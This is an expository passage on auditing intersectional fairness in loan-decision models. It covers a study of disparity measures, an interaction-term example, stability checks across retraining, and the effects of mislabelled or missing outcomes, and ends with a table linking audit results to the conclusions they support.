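Ranking intersectional subgroups does not show whether a disadvantage is specific to a combination of attributes. Unmarried women could rank last because unmarried people and women each have lower TPRs, or because something affects only unmarried women.

Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), tested whether existing measures can make this distinction. They generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants with different kinds of bias:

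| Dataset | Source of bias |
|---|---|
| No bias | none |
| Single-axis | gender only |
| Multiple | gender and race, with effects that add up |
| Intersectional | only the combination of gender and race |
| Compounded | gender, race and their combination |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures of disparity to the loan decisions. All four were close to zero for the dataset without bias, higher for the multiple dataset than for the intersectional one, and highest for the compounded one. The measures rose steadily when the researchers strengthened either the separate effects or the combined effect, so the same value could result from different kinds of bias. When they trained classifiers on the data, some measures showed disparities even for the dataset without bias.

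The comparison between multiple and intersectional bias is not entirely fair. The intersectional bias directly affected only Black women, while the multiple bias affected three of the four subgroups, so the lower values for intersectional bias may partly reflect the smaller number of people involved. The finding that the measures cannot identify the source of the bias is more secure, and it applies equally to tau, which uses only the order.

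An interaction term can separate the sources. For two attributes it compares all four combinations. If P is married men, Q married women, R unmarried men and S unmarried women, the interaction in the TPRs is

P − Q − R + S = 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.75 + 0.60 = −0.05

If the effects of sex and marital status added up, the TPR for unmarried women would be 0.65, but it is 0.60. The 95% margin of error for this 5-point interaction is about 17 points, so the lender can't tell whether the interaction is real. Uncertainty in all four TPRs contributes to the margin, which makes an effect specific to one combination of sex and marital status harder to detect than a gap between two subgroups. The base rates have an interaction of exactly zero here, so they alone would not explain an interaction in the TPRs if it were real.

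### Stability and sound labels

So far the model has stayed fixed, but a new random seed or training sample could change the order of the subgroups. The lender should retrain the model many times and record how often each pair keeps its order on the same test data. If R ranks above Q in only half of the runs, their order depends on the particular training run rather than on the training method.

The next test is to repeat the audit with data from other years and places. If the order of subgroups holds in only one sample, it is unlikely to add up to a lasting disadvantage. If it holds widely, the lender would need to compare its decisions with those of other active lenders and check whether they reject the same people. The earlier examples of competing lenders showed that overall access can be equal even when the order is the same at every lender.

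All these steps assume that the labels are right. If 25 of S's 200 recorded defaulters had actually repaid, the base rate in S would be 0.30, the same as in R. If the lender's model would have rejected all 25, S's TPR would be 0.40 instead of 0.60. This error could not be detected from the recorded labels alone. Pfohl and colleagues likewise note that detecting errors in biased data requires knowing how the bias arose.

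Missing labels cause a similar problem. A lender usually observes repayment only among people it approved, so both ordinary and weighted comparisons can be wrong unless the lender makes explicit assumptions about who is missing. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, or compare its labels with an independent record of the same outcome.

To test for perpetuation, the lender could introduce the model at randomly chosen branches and keep the old procedure at the others. After a few years it would compare the groups' repayment, income or wealth between the two sets of branches. Testing for naturalisation would need a survey experiment like the one described earlier.

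The table lists results that an auditor might get and the conclusion that each would support.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| High tau, but the order changes often across resamples | The data cannot establish the order |
| High tau and large gaps, with similar results from a calibrated model and no gap after controlling for the score | Unequal risk explains the order, provided that the labels are sound and the model uses the available information well |
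| The order disappears in a group-blind model | The model's use of group membership produces the order |
| The order remains in a group-blind model | Other features produce the order, through proxies for the group or real differences in risk |
| A group's TPR is well below that of a calibrated model, or a gap remains after controlling for the score | The model serves that group worse than it needs to, whatever tau is |
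| The base-rate order changes with a better label | The recorded order partly reflects measurement, so a match with it is not evidence of a real hierarchy |
| The order persists across retraining, datasets and systems that people must pass one after another | Disadvantage could accumulate, even if each gap is small |
| Gaps in later outcomes are wider where the model is in use than where it is not | The model perpetuates the hierarchy |
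| People who see the model's results become more likely to think the differences are natural | The results contribute to reification in the original sense |
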